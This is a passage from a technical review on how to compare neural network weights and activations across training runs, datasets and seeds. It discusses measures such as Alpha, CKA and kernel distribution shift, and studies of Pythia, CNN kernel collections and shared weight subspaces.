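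*Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) applies the same idea to activations in language models. It uses ten models trained on each objective, compares all 45 pairs, and calculates the interval by leaving out one whole model at a time.

### Thirty small networks

Krauss and colleagues used this design with three datasets of 28 by 28 pixel greyscale images: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and KMNIST (cursive Japanese characters). Each has 60,000 training images in ten classes. The networks had 784 inputs, 64 hidden ReLU units and ten outputs, with no biases. They trained ten networks per dataset for ten passes through the data, which gave 435 pairs of networks, 135 trained on the same dataset and 300 on different ones. Networks trained on the same dataset reached similar final accuracies, around 97.4% for digits,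 86.4% for clothing and 86.0% for Japanese characters.

Their main measure, Alpha, is the weighted share of entries in which two aligned matrices $A$ and $B$ disagree in sign:

$$d_\alpha(A,B) = \sum_{i,j} p_{ij}\, s_{ij}, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{|A_{ij}B_{ij}|^{\alpha}}{\sum_{m,n} |A_{mn}B_{mn}|^{\alpha}}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is 1 if the signs differ and 0 if they agree. The researchers set $\alpha = 2$, so entries that are large in both matrices dominate. The matrices of networks B and C from the first section make a small example:

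| Position | Network B | Network C | Squared product | Share of the total | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1, column 1 | 3 | 4 | 144 | 26.4% | Same |
| Row 1, column 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2% | Same |
| Row 2, column 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2% | Different |
| Row 2, column 2 | 4 | 5 | 400 | 73.3% | Same |

One sign in four differs, but Alpha is only 0.002 because the weights whose signs differ are small. If the 5 in network C were −5, Alpha would rise to 0.73. Multiplying a whole matrix by a positive number doesn't affect Alpha, so Alpha is exactly 0 between the base model and network A, whose weights are 1.5 times the base model's.

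Krauss and colleagues rescaled each hidden unit so that its incoming and outgoing weights had equal norms, aligned the units, and then averaged Alpha over the two weight matrices.

| Stage | Same dataset | Different datasets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.2688 | 0.2691 | 0.0003 |
| After half a pass | 0.0765 | 0.2361 | 0.1596 |
| After ten passes | 0.0789 | 0.2379 | 0.1590 |

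The 95% interval for the final difference runs from 0.1553 to 0.1627, and the difference had the same sign for all 30 networks. There was no detectable difference before training. It arose because networks trained on the same dataset grew more alike, while networks trained on different datasets ended up almost as dissimilar as untrained ones.

The narrow interval covers variation between runs, not between datasets. It implies that ten new runs on each of these datasets would very likely separate, but it can't be used to predict how far apart networks trained on a fourth dataset would be.

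### Where the weights differ

Averaging the two matrices gives the 640 output weights as much influence as the 50,176 input weights. The researchers therefore also reported each layer separately, using two more measures. Euclidean dissimilarity is the root mean square of the entrywise differences. Structural network dissimilarity (SND) averages $|a-b|/|a+b|$ over pairs of weights $a$ and $b$, counting a pair as 1 if the weights have opposite signs.

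| Measure | Between minus within, input weights | Between minus within, output weights |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 0.3057 | 0.0123 |
| Euclidean | 0.0279 | 0.0975 |
| SND | 0.0886 | 0.1772 |

All six values are reliably above zero. By Alpha, the dataset affects the input weights 25 times as much as the output weights, but by the other two measures it affects the output weights more. Scale could explain the Euclidean result, because the output weights start about 3.5 times as large as the input weights and their Euclidean gap is also 3.5 times as large. SND doesn't depend on overall scale, but it counts every weight equally, including the many input weights that probably stay close to their random starting values in every run.

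The alignment may partly explain the Alpha result. Between datasets, Alpha was 0.4568 for the input weights, close to the 0.5 expected of unrelated weights, and only 0.0190 for the output weights. The researchers paired units by calculating Alpha over each unit's 784 incoming and ten outgoing weights together, after scaling the two lists to equal norms. Ten weights have to be much larger than 784 to reach the same norm, and larger weights have more influence on Alpha. If the weights within each list were equally large, the ten outgoing weights would determine about 99% of the score. The method would then mostly pair units that raise and lower the outputs for the same class numbers.

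The numbering of the classes is arbitrary across datasets, so it might account for some of the gap in the input weights. One could test this by training more digit networks with the class numbers shuffled and checking whether their input weights also looked unrelated to those of the original digit networks. Krauss and colleagues don't report this test, but their comparison of activations avoids the problem.

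### Do the activations show the same grouping?

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two networks by their activations on the same images, without pairing units. Let $H$ be a table with one row per image and one column per hidden unit, and subtract each column's mean to get $\tilde H$. The product $K = \tilde H \tilde H^\top$ then records how similarly the network responds to every two images. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity between two networks' tables:

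$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K^{(A)}_{ij} K^{(B)}_{ij}}{\|K^{(A)}\|_F\,\|K^{(B)}\|_F}$$

Renumbering the units leaves $K$ unchanged. For example, if two images give activations of (2, 0) and (1, 1) after centring, their entry in $K$ is $2 \times 1 + 0 \times 1 = 2$. Swapping the units gives (0, 2) and (1, 1), and the entry is still 2.

On the 3,000 test images from the alignment check, the mean dissimilarity (1 − CKA) was 0.2544 between networks trained on the same dataset and 0.5758 between networks trained on different datasets. The difference of 0.3215 has an interval of 0.3123 to 0.3306. Shuffling the class numbers would only rename the outputs, so it couldn't produce this gap. The hidden layers of networks trained on different datasets respond differently to the same images.

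Alpha for the input weights and 1 − CKA had a correlation of 0.93 over all 435 pairs. The correlation was 0.65 among pairs with the same dataset and only 0.11 among pairs with different datasets, with an interval that included zero. The overall correlation is high because both measures are much higher for pairs with different datasets than for pairs with the same dataset, so it doesn't show that either measure could replace the other. Similarly, height and vocabulary correlate strongly in a group of toddlers and adults, even if they are almost unrelated among the adults.

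The measures therefore agree that the dataset matters, but they don't agree well on which pairs of networks trained on different datasets are furthest apart. These 300 pairs include all three combinations of digits, clothing and Japanese characters, so the weak correlation also suggests that the measures don't agree well on which datasets are most alike. An Alpha value shouldn't be used to measure the distance between two datasets.

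### Does the result depend on the alignment?

Krauss and colleagues repeated the comparison with weight matching from *Git Re-Basin*. They used a slightly different version of their own alignment for this benchmark, so its figure between datasets is higher than the 0.2379 above.

| | No alignment | Their own method | Weight matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha within datasets | – | 0.0789 | 0.0409 |
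| Alpha between datasets | – | 0.3015 | 0.1985 |
| Activation correlation within datasets | 0.0655 | 0.3078 | 0.4928 |
| Activation correlation between datasets | 0.0433 | 0.0520 | 0.1747 |

The activation correlation is the average over the 64 paired units. Weight matching gave a higher correlation than the paper's own method in all 435 pairs of networks. When the two networks were trained on different datasets, the paper's method hardly improved on the original, arbitrary numbering of the units, as we would expect if it relied too much on class numbers.

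The two methods agreed on only 16.5% of hidden units, compared with the 1.6% expected from random pairing. The gap between the groups appears under both methods, at 0.16 with weight matching and 0.22 with the paper's own method.

Rescaling also affects the difference in raw Alpha. The strongest rescaling tested lowered it from 0.1559 to 0.1008, and equalising each unit's norms completely removed the effect of rescaling.

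With equal norms and the main alignment, the dissimilarity between networks trained on the same dataset is 33% of the dissimilarity between networks trained on different datasets. The figure is 21% with weight matching and 44% with CKA. These percentages don't divide the difference into causes that add up exactly, but they suggest that roughly a fifth to a half of the dissimilarity in these networks would have appeared without any difference in the data.

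### The same images with a different question

The three datasets differ in both their images and the task the network learns. To separate the effects of the two, Krauss and colleagues trained ten pairs of networks on the same MNIST images. Both networks in a pair started from identical input weights and received the images in the same order. One learned to identify the digit and the other to classify it as odd or even.

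The task a network is trained on affects its weights, even if the images don't change. After training, Alpha for the input weights was 0.0367 between networks with the same task and 0.0812 between networks with different tasks, a difference of 0.0445 (interval 0.0411 to 0.0479). CKA also separated the tasks, with a dissimilarity of 0.1969 for the same task and 0.3335 for different tasks.

Starting from identical input weights made little difference to this measure. Networks with different tasks scored 0.0786 if they had shared those starting weights and 0.0815 if they hadn't.

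The researchers couldn't compare the output weights, because naming digits needs ten outputs and judging odd or even needs two. The number of outputs may also have affected the input weights, since it determines how many separate error signals reach the hidden layer. Using two questions with two answers each, such as "odd or even?" and "five or more?", would avoid both problems.

### How early the dataset shows

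In another experiment, Krauss and colleagues trained five networks per dataset and saved their weights after 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 updates, then at wider intervals up to 470. After two updates, mean accuracy had risen from 10% to 41%, while the input weights had moved by 8% of their original norm and the output weights by 6%.

CKA already separated the datasets at this point, with a difference of 0.0860. Alpha did so after four updates, with a difference of 0.1322, more than four fifths of its final value in the main experiment. The networks needed 64 updates to make 90% of their gains in accuracy, so their weights became characteristic of their dataset while they were still learning the task.

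These small changes have a large effect because gradient descent adds multiples of the training images to each unit's incoming weights. A random list of 784 weights has a cosine similarity of only about 0.04 with any given image. A change in the direction of the image, with 8% of the weights' norm, therefore affects the unit's response to that image about twice as much as the original weights do. The weights of networks trained on the same dataset change in similar ways from the start, which probably explains why the networks become recognisable so soon.

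The researchers suggest that useful solutions may lie close to most random starting points because so many sets of weights compute the same function. They acknowledge that they didn't measure those distances. Even if there are many equivalent sets of weights, they may all be far from a given starting point.

### How much of the random start survives?

Other evidence suggests that trained weights depend heavily on their starting values. In *The structure dilemma in biological and artificial neural networks*, Pircher, Pircher and colleagues (2021) trained several kinds of networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, including some wired like the nervous system of a small worm. They compared weights using Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two lists rank their entries. The ranking of trained weights closely matched that of their starting weights, while the weights of networks with independent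 starting values were uncorrelated. Networks that started with the same weights but trained on different datasets ended up with nearly identical weights.

The researchers found no relation between networks trained from independent starts, which isn't surprising because they didn't align the units. They did reduce each network to its strongest connections and test whether renumbering the units could make two networks identical, and they ruled this out in most cases. But that test can't detect the partial similarity that Krauss and colleagues found.

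The strong effect of a shared start is harder to reconcile with the 0.0786 and 0.0815 in the odd-or-even experiment. A likely reason for the discrepancy is the choice of measure. A rank correlation counts every weight, including thousands that training hardly moves. Alpha mostly counts the largest weights, which are probably the ones that training moved most. Two networks can therefore get most of their weights from a common start while their largest weights depend mainly on the task.

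Pircher and colleagues concluded from the small weight changes that networks learn mainly by adjusting their biases. The later results make this doubtful, since Krauss and colleagues' networks had no biases and still reached 97% accuracy on digits. In one of Pircher and colleagues' own experiments, training only the biases of a network with noisy, frozen weights brought accuracy to just 50%.

The training recipe also affects how long a network depends on its starting weights. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 from random weights at 25 overall scales. With plain gradient descent, a low learning rate and batches of 128, every network fitted at least 99.5% of its training images, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through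 the data instead of 300 left this gap almost unchanged.

The spread was 4.3 points with the Adam optimiser, but it disappeared with a well-tuned recipe for gradient descent that included a higher learning rate, momentum and weight decay. Over the tens of thousands of steps in that recipe, weight decay would shrink the weights' original values to less than a millionth of their size.

Das and colleagues varied only the scale of the starting weights and averaged over ten seeds, so their result doesn't show that networks with different seeds become alike under the tuned recipe. Even if a network's final weights no longer reflect the scale of its starting weights, they can still reflect which unit came to detect which feature early in training. A comparison therefore still needs a baseline of repeated runs that use the same recipe.

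### Language models that differ only in their seed

Few groups can afford to train a language model ten times. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds nine runs to the existing Pythia model at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All the runs use the same English text, the Pile. The seed changes both the random initial weights and the way documents are packed into training sequences, so these runs can't be used to separate the two effects.

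The models reached similar average scores but often gave different answers. On two sets of science questions, agreement between seeds settled at about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Summary statistics of the weights, such as norms and variances, mostly went through the same phases at about the same training steps. The individual weights could still have differed, since networks with entirely different weights can have the same norm.

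Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters had sudden jumps in the loss and poorer final scores. Their weight statistics diverged from those of the other runs long before their test results did. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) found that the outputs of these two models were also much further from those of the other models. If a researcher had trained only one model per dataset and used one of these seeds, the instability would have looked like an effect of the data.

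More training doesn't necessarily make models with different seeds more alike. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predicted next-word probabilities of five Pythia runs at each size. The predictions became more similar up to about step 256, while the models were learning how common each word is. They then diverged sharply until about step 2,000, as the models began to use context, even though every model was still improving. Afterwards the larger models slowly converged again, while the smallest finished about as far apart as they had started. Rare words and content words, such as nouns and verbs, differed most between seeds, so a comparison that focuses on specialised vocabulary needs an especially careful baseline.

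A model's overall organisation seems more repeatable across runs than its individual neurons. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found the same large-scale structure in four seeds of a small model, with some smaller differences that it couldn't explain. *Logic Before Language* (2026) used CKA to compare the layers within each model and found nearly the same pattern across three seeds. But *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) correlated the neurons of five GPT-2 models over 100 million tokens and found that only 1% to 5% consistently responded to the same inputs across models. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that such neurons appear early in training and that over 80% of them keep this property in later stages.

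Directions in activation space don't reliably carry over between runs either. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) built three steering vectors from one run of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model. A steering vector is a list of numbers added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Applied unchanged to runs with other seeds, the vectors disturbed the outputs 1.8 to 10 times as much as in the original model.

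A difference in seed alone can make two models distinguishable. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) describes a statistical fingerprint in a model's outputs and hidden activations that exists before training and persists through about 10 billion tokens of it. Models trained on identical data in identical order still had different fingerprints. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, found that generated text can be traced to the model that wrote it, even among models that differ only in their seed. Being able to tell two models apart therefore does not show that they learned from different data.

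### From one hidden layer to deep networks

The same design works for networks of any depth, but alignment is less reliable in deep ones. Weight matching may miss a good pairing, which raises dissimilarity both within and between datasets and can hide a real difference. If few neurons in GPT-2 have counterparts in other runs, many of the pairs would mean little even with the best matching. A clear gap in a deep network would still be evidence that the data has an effect, but finding no gap could just mean that the alignment had failed. CKA avoids this problem, but it compares activations rather than weights.

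Krauss and colleagues also note that their images were small and similar in format, that their main networks all had the same width, and that most experiments used one training recipe. They aligned each pair of networks separately, so the pairings may be inconsistent. For example, unit 5 of network A may match unit 9 of network B, and unit 9 of B may match unit 2 of network C, while aligning A directly with C matches unit 5 to unit 7. Averaging the networks' weights or describing a typical digit network would require a common numbering of units across all the networks.

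For language models, the ten Pythia runs per size can be compared with each other to measure differences within a dataset, but measuring differences between datasets also requires repeated runs on another text collection. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) trained two 160-million-parameter models on a different collection, DCLM, starting from the same initial weights as two existing models of that size. Across these four models, the initial weights and the dataset vary separately, but each combination has only one run, so the ordinary variation between repeated runs of the same combination can't be measured.

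The same study shows how hard it is to hold the run constant. It tested whether a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's outputs, which works better when the two models share a starting point. A rerun of the original 160-million-parameter model with the same seed passed traits to and from the original only about as well as models that shared a starting point but saw their data in a different order.

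The design takes much less compute with fine-tuning. Ten runs on each of two small datasets, all from one base model, need no alignment, so the weight changes ΔW can be compared directly within and between datasets. Because the runs start from the same weights, the baseline for run-to-run variation has to come from changing the batch order and any newly added random weights, such as the initial factors in LoRA.

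## Can weights be compared without pairing individual units?

Pairing hidden units becomes unreliable in deep networks, and when the datasets differ, some units may have no counterpart. Many questions about training data can be answered without pairing. A researcher can treat each layer's units as a sample from a population and ask whether the weights of two layers come from the same distribution, just as one can compare the heights of Dutch and Japanese adults without matching individuals.

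A convenient summary of such a population is the covariance matrix. If $u_k$ is the list of incoming weights of unit $k$, then over $n$ units, leaving out the mean for simplicity,

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} u_k u_k^\top$$

Its eigenvectors are the directions along which the units' weights vary, and each eigenvalue gives the variance along its direction. The order of the units drops out of the sum. Networks S and T from the second section compute the same function with their units in opposite order. Once every unit has incoming and outgoing weights of equal norm, both networks have a covariance matrix with 1 and 1.5 on the diagonal. (At their original scales, S has 0.5 and 0.5 and T has 0.125 and 2, so rescaling still needs attention.)

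Each row and column of $C$ corresponds to one of the layer's inputs, so two networks' covariances are comparable only if their inputs match. They match in the first layer, because the inputs are pixels. In deeper layers, the inputs are the previous layer's units, which are numbered arbitrarily. One workaround is to consider only the positions inside a convolutional kernel, since "top left" means the same in every network. Another is to align the previous layer's activations first.

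### A collection of 1.4 billion kernels

In *CNN Filter DB*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) compared positions inside kernels. They gathered 1,464,797,156 3 by 3 kernels from 647 convolutional networks. The networks perform 11 tasks and were trained on 71 datasets, which the researchers sorted into 16 visual categories, such as natural scenes, medical scans and astronomy. More than half of the networks (355) are ImageNet classifiers.

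They first divided each kernel by its largest absolute entry, which removes its strength and keeps its shape. They then stacked the kernels into a table with nine columns, subtracted the column means and applied singular value decomposition. This gives nine principal components $v_1, \dots, v_9$, which are 3 by 3 patterns ordered by how much of the variation they explain. Each scaled kernel is the mean kernel plus a weighted sum of these patterns, with coefficients $c_1, \dots, c_9$.

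To compare two groups of kernels, the researchers made a histogram of each coefficient in each group, with 70 bins. If $P_i$ and $Q_i$ are the two histograms for component $i$, and $a_i$ is that component's share of the variance, the distribution shift is

$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{9} a_i \sum_{x} \big(P_i(x) - Q_i(x)\big)\,\log\frac{P_i(x)}{Q_i(x)}$$

where $x$ runs over the bins. Identical histograms give 0. For a histogram with only two bins, a split of 50–50 against 80–20 gives 0.42. An empty bin would make the logarithm infinite, so the researchers gave every bin a small minimum value. For histograms with sharp spikes and many empty bins, the size of $D$ depends partly on that choice.

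The measure does not depend on which channels each kernel connects. Randomly shuffling all the kernels in a layer would almost certainly stop the network from working, but $D$ between the original and shuffled networks would be exactly zero. A small $D$ therefore shows only that two networks use similar kernel shapes in similar proportions, not that they have learned the same thing.

### How far do the kernels differ?

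Gavrikov and Keuper trained some networks several times on CIFAR-10, changing only the seed. The shift between runs stayed below 0.00053 for ResNet-9, a small classifier, and below 0.026 for MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones. The baseline therefore depends heavily on the architecture.

Most visual categories had similar distributions. Medical images were the clearest exception, and computer-generated fractals also differed somewhat. The texture category contained only one network, so its result may reflect peculiarities of that network.

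Kernels from networks trained for classification, segmentation (labelling every pixel) and object detection were alike. The researchers find this unsurprising because segmentation and detection networks typically contain a classifier as their main component. If that classifier started from ImageNet weights, as is common, some of the similarity would come from the shared starting point. The clearest outliers were the kernels of discriminators, networks that learn to tell generated images from real ones, which looked almost random.

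Kernels also differed more the further apart their layers were, and those in the last tenth of the network were the most distinctive. Among classifiers, the largest shifts between models were in the first and last layers. Gavrikov and Keuper see this as evidence against the usual advice to freeze the early layers during fine-tuning.

They describe the shifts as low overall, but the mean shift on the first component over all pairs of models was 0.90, more than 30 times the MobileNetV2 limit from the seed baseline. Those pairs differ in architecture, task and training recipe as well as in data, so the shift can't be attributed to any one of these. The finding that most categories don't stand out from one another doesn't mean that networks trained on different data differ as little as repeated runs.

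The researchers conclude from this that pre-training can succeed on any images that are numerous and varied enough. The evidence supports this for the shapes of 3 by 3 kernels but provides little information about the connections between channels, which also have to suit the new task.

### When a layer has little to learn

A population of kernels can look unusual because much of the layer learned nothing useful. Gavrikov and Keuper call such layers degenerated and use two numbers to find them. Sparsity is the share of kernels whose nine entries are all close to zero. Entropy describes how evenly the variance spreads over the principal components of a single layer:

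$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{9} a_i \log_{10} a_i$$

If one component accounts for everything, $H$ is 0 and the kernels are scaled copies of one pattern. If all nine have equal shares, $H$ is about 0.95, as in a layer of random numbers. If two components have shares of 90% and 10%, $H$ is 0.14. Across the collection, average sparsity was 12%, but in about a tenth of the layers more than half the kernels were close to zero.

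One cause is a network that is too large for its dataset. The researchers trained identical networks with the same settings on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have the same number of images but 10 and 100 classes respectively. The CIFAR-10 networks had more sparse kernels, and their entropy fell faster from layer to layer. Some of their deep layers contained little more than scaled copies of the same kernels.

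This can easily be mistaken for an effect of image content. The medical networks had spikes in their histograms and extreme sparsity in the last 80% of their depth, and the handwriting category consisted entirely of oversized networks. An oversized network trained on a few thousand easy photographs could show the same spikes, so the large $D$ between scans and photographs is not enough to show that medical images call for different kernels. The data do matter, as the CIFAR comparison shows, but through how much network capacity is needed to fit them. Training networks of several sizes on each dataset, and comparing those with similar sparsity and entropy, would separate the effect of image content from that of excess capacity.

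Gavrikov and Keuper attribute most of the shifts in their collection to degeneration, partly because classifiers without degenerated layers had a smaller average shift from other tasks. But when they removed the kernels of degenerated layers in a separate test, they found no clear correlation between degeneration and shift. They suspect that their thresholds caused this result. Degeneration fits the medical and handwriting networks well as an explanation, but it hasn't yet been established for the collection as a whole.

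### Separating space from channels

Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, also compare the connections between channels. They trained VGG-11, an image classifier with eight convolutional layers, on ImageNet with 7 by 7 kernels. For each layer, they calculated the 49 by 49 covariance matrix between kernel positions, averaged over all pairs of input and output channels.

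From the second layer onwards, the leading eigenvectors were the same few smooth patterns at every depth. Layers differed mainly in their eigenvalues, which measure how much they used each pattern. Similar patterns appeared with 3 by 3 and 5 by 5 kernels, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and even when the researchers gave the ImageNet images random labels. These patterns therefore carry very little information about which dataset a network was trained on.

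Guth and Ménard next built a network with fixed spatial filters. Each channel passes through ten kernels, which are the five leading patterns and their negatives. Training changes only a single matrix in each layer that mixes the channels, so that matrix contains everything the layer learns from the data. This network recovers most of the ordinary network's performance.

To compare these matrices, they had to align the layers' inputs. If $\phi(x)$ and $\phi'(x)$ are the activations of two networks for the same image $x$, they look for the orthogonal matrix $A$ (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) that minimises

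$$\mathbb{E}\,\|A\,\phi(x) - \phi'(x)\|^2$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images. This is the Procrustes problem, which singular value decomposition solves exactly. If the fit is good, a unit with incoming weights $w$ in the first network responds like a unit with weights $Aw$ in the second, since $Aw \cdot A\phi(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$. The covariance $C$ becomes $ACA^\top$, which can be compared with the second network's covariance.

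### Removing noise and setting a scale

A covariance estimated from a few hundred units contains a lot of chance variation, mostly left over from the random initial weights. Guth and Ménard scale the weights so that their initial variance is 1 and let $\gamma$ be the number of inputs divided by the number of units. Random weights alone produce eigenvalues up to about $(1+\sqrt\gamma)^2$, so the researchers estimate the learned part by setting everything below this limit to zero and shrinking the rest. With as many inputs as units, the limit is 4, and an eigenvalue of 6 shrinks to 3.7.

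They compare the leading eigenvectors one by one and also calculate an overall similarity:

$$\cos(C_1, C_2) = \frac{\|C_1^{1/2} C_2^{1/2}\|_*}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr} C_1 \,\operatorname{tr} C_2}}$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. This measure can be high for covariances that have little in common. For example, it is 0.8 for two diagonal matrices with entries (4, 1) and (1, 4), although the main direction of the first is the minor direction of the second. Rotating the first matrix by a random angle would give about 0.9 on average.

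The researchers therefore rescale the result so that comparing $C_1$ with a random rotation of itself gives 0. To set the value for 1, they draw random weights from the estimated distribution, re-estimate the covariance from them and compare it with $C_1$. A score of 1 means that two networks are as similar as two samples from one population.

### Which layers look alike?

Guth and Ménard compared networks trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with all images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. As a reference, they trained two networks on ImageNet with different random starts. The leading channel eigenvectors of these two networks were very similar.

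Networks trained on different datasets, including two trained on separate sets of 100 ImageNet classes, also had similar leading eigenvectors over a range of layers. The similarity decreased steadily with depth and vanished towards the classifier. Datasets with more classes or more varied pictures produced more relevant directions, so the dataset affected the eigenvalues even where the leading eigenvectors were similar.

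The natural explanation for the decline is that deep layers become specific to their task, but part of it could also come from the alignment. A rotation can fit well only if both networks represent the same pairs of images as similar, and this may be less true in the deep layers of networks trained on different datasets. The fitting error at each layer would indicate how reliable the comparison is there.

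Shared directions may partly reflect the statistics of photographs, but the images alone don't seem to determine them. All these networks were trained on photographs, and gradient descent adds combinations of a layer's inputs to its weights, as derived in the third section. Random labels provide a partial control because they change the task but keep the images. The channel covariances of networks trained on true and random labels had a normalised similarity of only about 0.2, much lower than expected if the images alone determined the directions. Networks trained on two different sets of random labels were highly similar up to layer 5.

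However, the networks with random labels also trained for four times as long, which could explain part of the low similarity. Training a network on true labels for the same time would show whether it does.

The design also has fewer repeats than the one in the previous section, which used thirty networks. The seed-only reference for true labels comes from ImageNet, not from each dataset, so small differences between pairs of datasets mean little. All the datasets contain natural photographs, so further tests are needed before extending the result to digits, X-rays or turbulent flows.

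### Do hundreds of models share one subspace?

Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) make a much broader claim in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*. They report that, in each layer, networks with the same architecture converge to a shared low-dimensional subspace (the set of all combinations of a few weight directions), whatever their initialisation, task or domain. They analysed over 1,200 models, including 500 vision transformers, 500 LoRA additions to the language model Mistral-7B, 177 GPT-2 models and 50 Llama-3 models with 8 billion parameters.

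The method stacks the matching weight matrices of many models, subtracts a mean and finds the directions that account for most of the variance. It then projects a model's weights onto those directions and tests the resulting model. Projecting onto a 16-dimensional subspace lowered accuracy from 91.3% to 87.8% for five vision transformers that were not used to find the directions.

The obvious baseline is the similarity that comes from a shared base model. The Llama models are all fine-tuned, and many of the vision transformers have names that begin with the name of one public base model. As networks A and B in the first section showed, models with a common base can look nearly identical even if their weight differences from that base have nothing in common.

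Subtracting a mean removes the base only if it is the mean of whole models, entry by entry. The algorithm that Kaushik and colleagues print averages over the models and also over the remaining dimensions of the matrix. For the small base model from the first section, this leaves

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 1.5 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & -1.5 \\ -2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

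Every fine-tuned copy would contribute this same remainder, so its direction would show up as shared in the analysis. The researchers acknowledge that their centring differs from the version that cancels the base weights, and they leave experiments isolating individual factors to future work.

Subtracting the mean model would solve that problem but complicate the accuracy test. The mean of many fine-tuned models is close to the base model, so a reconstruction could work fairly well even without any shared directions. The test therefore needs to compare the reconstruction with the mean model alone.

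### What the LoRA models add

LoRA additions are a better test because they don't contain the base weights. All 500 have rank 16, so their $A$ matrices provide 8,000 lists of weights. If the lists were unrelated, 16 directions would hold only about 1% of the variance in a layer with 4,096 inputs, as most layers in Mistral-7B have. Kaushik and colleagues find most of the information in 16 or fewer directions, which chance doesn't explain.

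Shared directions might still come from a shared initialization. Runs with the same seed would begin with the same 16 random rows in $A$. If training changed those rows only slightly, they would appear as 16 shared directions without any learning. Comparing the products $BA$ would largely avoid mistaking these starting values for learned structure. It would also remove the ambiguity between the two factors that the researchers point out.

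Another of their experiments suggests that the directions do carry something learned. They rebuilt the additions for nine held-out tasks, using directions from a growing number of other models, and scored the outputs by their overlap with reference answers:

| Models used to find the directions | Score |
|---|---|
| 50 | 55.8 |
| 150 | 66.1 |
| 250 | 71.9 |
| 450 | 72.3 |
| Original LoRA additions | 73.7 |

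If the shared directions came only from identical starting values, 50 models should have been enough. The improvement is consistent with a subspace that depends on including many tasks. But every model adapts the same base, so the result can't show that separately trained language models would share the directions. Repeated runs on a single task with different seeds would be a suitable baseline, since they would show how much overlap the base model and training recipe produce on their own.

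### Networks trained from scratch

Kaushik and colleagues also analysed nine ResNet-50 classifiers, each trained from its own random start, on datasets ranging from ImageNet to faces, radiology images and house numbers. For each of five networks, they found directions shared by the other eight and rebuilt the held-out network from those directions. The rebuilt networks had a mean accuracy of 77.9% when the directions captured 80% of the variance, compared with 81.0% for the original networks. Accuracy was 56.7% when the directions captured 60%.

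These networks share no base model, but the method again compares only the shapes of kernels. It turns each 3 by 3 kernel into a list of nine numbers and looks for common directions among the lists. These directions do compress the kernels, since the published parameter counts imply that, at the 80% level, a kernel needs fewer than two of the nine directions on average.

ResNet-50 also contains many 1 by 1 kernels, which only mix channels and hold slightly more than half of its convolutional weights. Each of these kernels is a single number, so the method as described has nothing to compress and leaves it unchanged. The rebuilt network also keeps its own coefficients for every 3 by 3 kernel, so it retains everything specific about how it combines channels. The experiment therefore extends Guth and Ménard's finding about spatial patterns to more varied datasets, but it doesn't show that independently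 trained networks share directions in their channel weights.

The paper's test on 3D shapes comes closer to supporting that stronger claim. Twenty networks, all started from random weights, each learned a different shape, and the analysis covered whole weight matrices. When the networks were rebuilt using only the directions holding 95% of the variance, their average error against the true shapes rose from 0.051 to 0.087. However, each network had helped to determine those directions, so this doesn't show that a new network would fit the same subspace.

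### Same covariance, different weights

Krauss and colleagues found that aligned weights clearly separated networks by dataset. Guth and Ménard found shared covariance directions across datasets. Both findings can be true because many different sets of units have the same covariance.

Suppose one network has two units with incoming weights $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, which respond to the brightness of a picture's left and right halves. A second network has units with weights $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(0.71, -0.71)$, which respond to total brightness and to the contrast between the halves. Both sets of weights have the same covariance matrix, with 0.5 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. But the best pairing of their units has a cosine similarity of only 0.71, and the two layers pass on different information after ReLU.

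The same holds for larger layers. If $U$ is a matrix with one unit per row and $Q$ is any orthogonal matrix, then

$$(QU)^\top (QU) = U^\top Q^\top Q\, U = U^\top U$$

so mixing the units by $Q$ leaves their covariance unchanged. For a layer of 64 units, 2,016 numbers in $Q$ are free to vary. Two datasets could lead to different choices of $Q$ within the same covariance. They could also produce the same eigenvectors with different eigenvalues, as Guth and Ménard's counts of relevant directions suggest. In either case, a comparison of individual weights could separate the datasets while their main directions agreed.

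The two studies also used different kinds of images, and the shared directions may not extend from photographs to digits and clothing. Krauss and colleagues' thirty networks would allow a direct test. Their first layers all receive pixels, so a researcher could average the covariances over the ten runs on each dataset without aligning them or matching units. With 784 inputs and 64 units, the variance along a learned direction has to exceed about 20 times the initial variance to stand out from the noise. Averaging over ten runs, which together have 640 units, would lower that limit to about 4.4 times.

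## What do the main directions of a fine-tuning difference reveal in language models?

Kaushik and colleagues looked for directions that hundreds of networks share. Researchers can also apply singular value decomposition (SVD) to the weight difference of a single fine-tuned model, to find out what that model learned. SVD writes ΔW as a sum:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

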